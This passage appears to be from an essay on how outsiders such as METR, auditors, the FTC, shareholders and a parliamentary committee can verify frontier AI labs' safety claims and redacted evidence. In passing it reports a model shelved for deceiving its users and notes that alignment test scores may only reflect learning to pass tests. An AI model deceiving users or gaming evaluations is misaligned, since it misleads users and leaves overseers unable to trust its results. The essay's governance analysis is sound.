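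The answers for GPT-6.1 Astra are mostly unknown, though that is no reason to think badly of OpenAI's decision to shelve it. Not selling a model that deceives its users is plainly sensible, but the public account of the model's failures comes from OpenAI. The company could let outside testers run their own deception tests on the model without selling it to anybody.

Adding up the answers to score each company would be a mistake. A confirmed danger doesn't cancel out a missing end date, and a single score would hide differences between a company's decisions. Anthropic made both the best-supported and the worst-supported decisions in the table within about two months. An unknown shouldn't count as a failure, but if unknowns never counted against a lab, the easiest way to do well would be to publish nothing. Outsiders should therefore ask the lab for the missing answer and note if it refuses.

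### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some of the missing answers exist inside the companies, and METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access to Anthropic's internal data as "unprecedented". Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and that METR accepted no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

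According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It saw test scores for unreleased models and measurements from inside training runs, and it could ask researchers what the numbers meant. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR never tried the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

With this access, METR found a problem in Anthropic's August risk report that nobody could have found from the public version. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's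 main indicators. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two".

The public sentence was true if the estimate of 1.97 was right, since that is less than 2. But readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3. The difference mattered because a doubling of pace is the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. Anthropic should have disclosed that its indicator was only 1.5 percent below that threshold and that it thought it might already be over.

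Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. METR recorded that reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa writes.

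METR had published an earlier review without redactions, even though its terms looked worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic had the right to veto that review entirely. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The later team saw far more, so there was more that Anthropic might want to redact. An unredacted report can therefore mean either that the lab was open or that the evaluator saw nothing sensitive.

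The terms have since improved. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic still decides whether to invite METR back. An evaluator that needs a lab's cooperation for its next study has some reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money, though METR's reviews don't seem to have been softened.

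### Auditors, regulators and shareholders

Other outsiders have legal powers that METR lacks, but most of them are looking for something else.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can compel | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, documents and staff | Nothing | Its conclusions, and where the redactions are |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Unknown | Nothing, unless their contracts allow it | Unknown |
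| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony it demands | Both, with a court's help if necessary | Little, unless it brings a case |
| Shareholders who sue | Public filings, then internal documents if the case survives | Documents and testimony, through a court | Whatever comes out in court |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard for the first month.

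The lab will also be the auditor's customer. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, and regulators can punish an auditor who approves false figures. The Accord has no similar legal backing yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible condition that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. An outsider would want to know how much other business a large consulting firm like Accenture does with the lab.

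Even an auditor friendly to the lab could settle some of the table's unknowns if it had access to usage records. It could determine how many chips a restriction freed and how much revenue the lab made from them, or whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company decided not to sell it. The auditor could answer either question without publishing anything dangerous.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony from labs. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

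The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which suits some of these cases better than others. Whether Fable 5's hidden limit misled customers is a fairly ordinary consumer question, and so is whether Anthropic keeps its promise not to train on the records it now stores for 30 days. Neither is publicly known to be part of the inquiry. Whether Anthropic should have admitted a mid-sized bank to Project Glasswing has little to do with deceiving consumers, so the FTC could have no case to bring even after reading every relevant email.

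An investigator can have motives too. The FTC belongs to a government that has fought Anthropic in court, and Anthropic had warned investors that officials might single it out. A claim by the FTC, like one by a lab's competitor, would deserve more trust if published documents supported it.

Shareholders have the strongest legal claim if a lab lies to them. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A lab may be tempted to tell investors and governments different things, but false statements to investors are expensive.

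No official certifies the truth of those statements beforehand. On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic notes that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue afterwards if the final version contained a false statement about something important, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

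Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83, the company turned out to have misdescribed its safeguards, and the price fell to $60. The buyer could claim up to $23 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Across millions of shares, that liability gives Anthropic good reason to have lawyers check every sentence.

This pressure may already have had an effect. In August Anthropic told the public that AI hadn't yet doubled its pace. In early November it wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra noted, and in an amended version on the 10th it said it had met the threshold. By then Anthropic had more evidence, and METR had just published its own, so the law alone doesn't explain the plainer wording.

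Investor law has large gaps. Courts usually treat a phrase like "committed to safety" as too vague to be false. The law lets shareholders sue only over lost money, so it gives no claim to someone harmed by a model, and shareholders can't sue over an exaggerated danger if the exaggeration keeps the share price up. A judge can also dismiss a case before the shareholders see any internal documents. OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public, so section 11 doesn't apply to it yet. Its private investors could still sue for fraud, but they would have to show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly.

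### Checking a secret without spreading it

Labs have a serious objection to this scrutiny, because full disclosure could be dangerous. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods, anyone could use them against systems that still rely on the old cryptography. Anthropic might also teach a careless developer how to build powerful models faster if it published everything METR saw. If outsiders demanded full disclosure as proof of responsibility, a lab that was right about the danger would have to either release harmful information or be judged irresponsible.

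Confidential review avoids most of this problem. The reviewer reads the evidence, keeps it secret and publishes a conclusion. For the conclusion to be credible, the lab shouldn't be able to pick a friendly reviewer or suppress an unfavorable result.

Outsiders can test some claims about secret methods with even less trust in the lab. Many cryptographic systems use a pair of keys, a public one that anyone may see and a private one that its owner keeps. If a lab claims it can work out the private key from the public one, a reviewer could create 20 new pairs, send the lab only the public keys, and check whether it returns the right private ones. The lab couldn't do that by guessing, and the reviewer would learn nothing about the method.

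An outside reviewer can run a claimed attack on encryption only if it is fast enough. Suppose breaking a key used to take 2¹²⁸ steps and the new method takes 2¹⁰⁰. That is about 268 million times fewer steps, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. The reviewer would instead have to try the method on much shorter keys or read the mathematics.

Confidential reviewers can have their own interests. The NSA was among the agencies that announced the cryptographic discoveries, and an agency that collects foreign intelligence might want other countries to keep using weak cryptography. In this case it publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which would make the weaknesses less useful for spying. Still, a foreign government might prefer to hear from a reviewer that doesn't collect intelligence.

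Each additional reviewer increases the risk that a lab's secrets will leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A lab can reasonably insist that reviewers work on its own computers, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic. The risk of leaks is a reason to choose a few reviewers carefully and to pay for their security.

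A more basic problem is that reviewers don't agree on how to measure some of the risks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standard claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could mark true or false. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on tests. If experts must rely on judgement, other experts need to see the evidence so they can argue with them and improve the methods.

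Cotra's objection applies much more to METR's estimate than to the cryptography. Mathematicians know how to check a cryptographic attack, so one competent reviewer may be enough. METR's team wasn't unanimous about how fast Anthropic was moving, and outsiders can't tell whether the dissenters had a good point. It would help to have several independent teams read the same redacted evidence, especially if each published its estimate before seeing the others'.

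Labs would need a reason to let outsiders in. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies that volunteer. A certified company would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would oversee whole companies instead of single models, so they could also examine how a company uses its models internally. Because companies might shop around for the most lenient certifier, Ball includes safeguards against that. But the legal protection would also limit outside scrutiny, because victims who can't sue can't use a court to get the lab's documents.

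Mowshowitz accepts that without redactions there would be no METR report, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A committee of the British Parliament has already asked for it. On 4 December Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused. White (2026) wrote that the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

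The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians is more likely than METR to leak the report and less able to interpret training data. It could instead let Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests its models, read the full report and brief the committee. If it refuses that too, the risk of helping other developers becomes a much weaker explanation for withholding the report, because the institute doesn't build models that compete with Claude.
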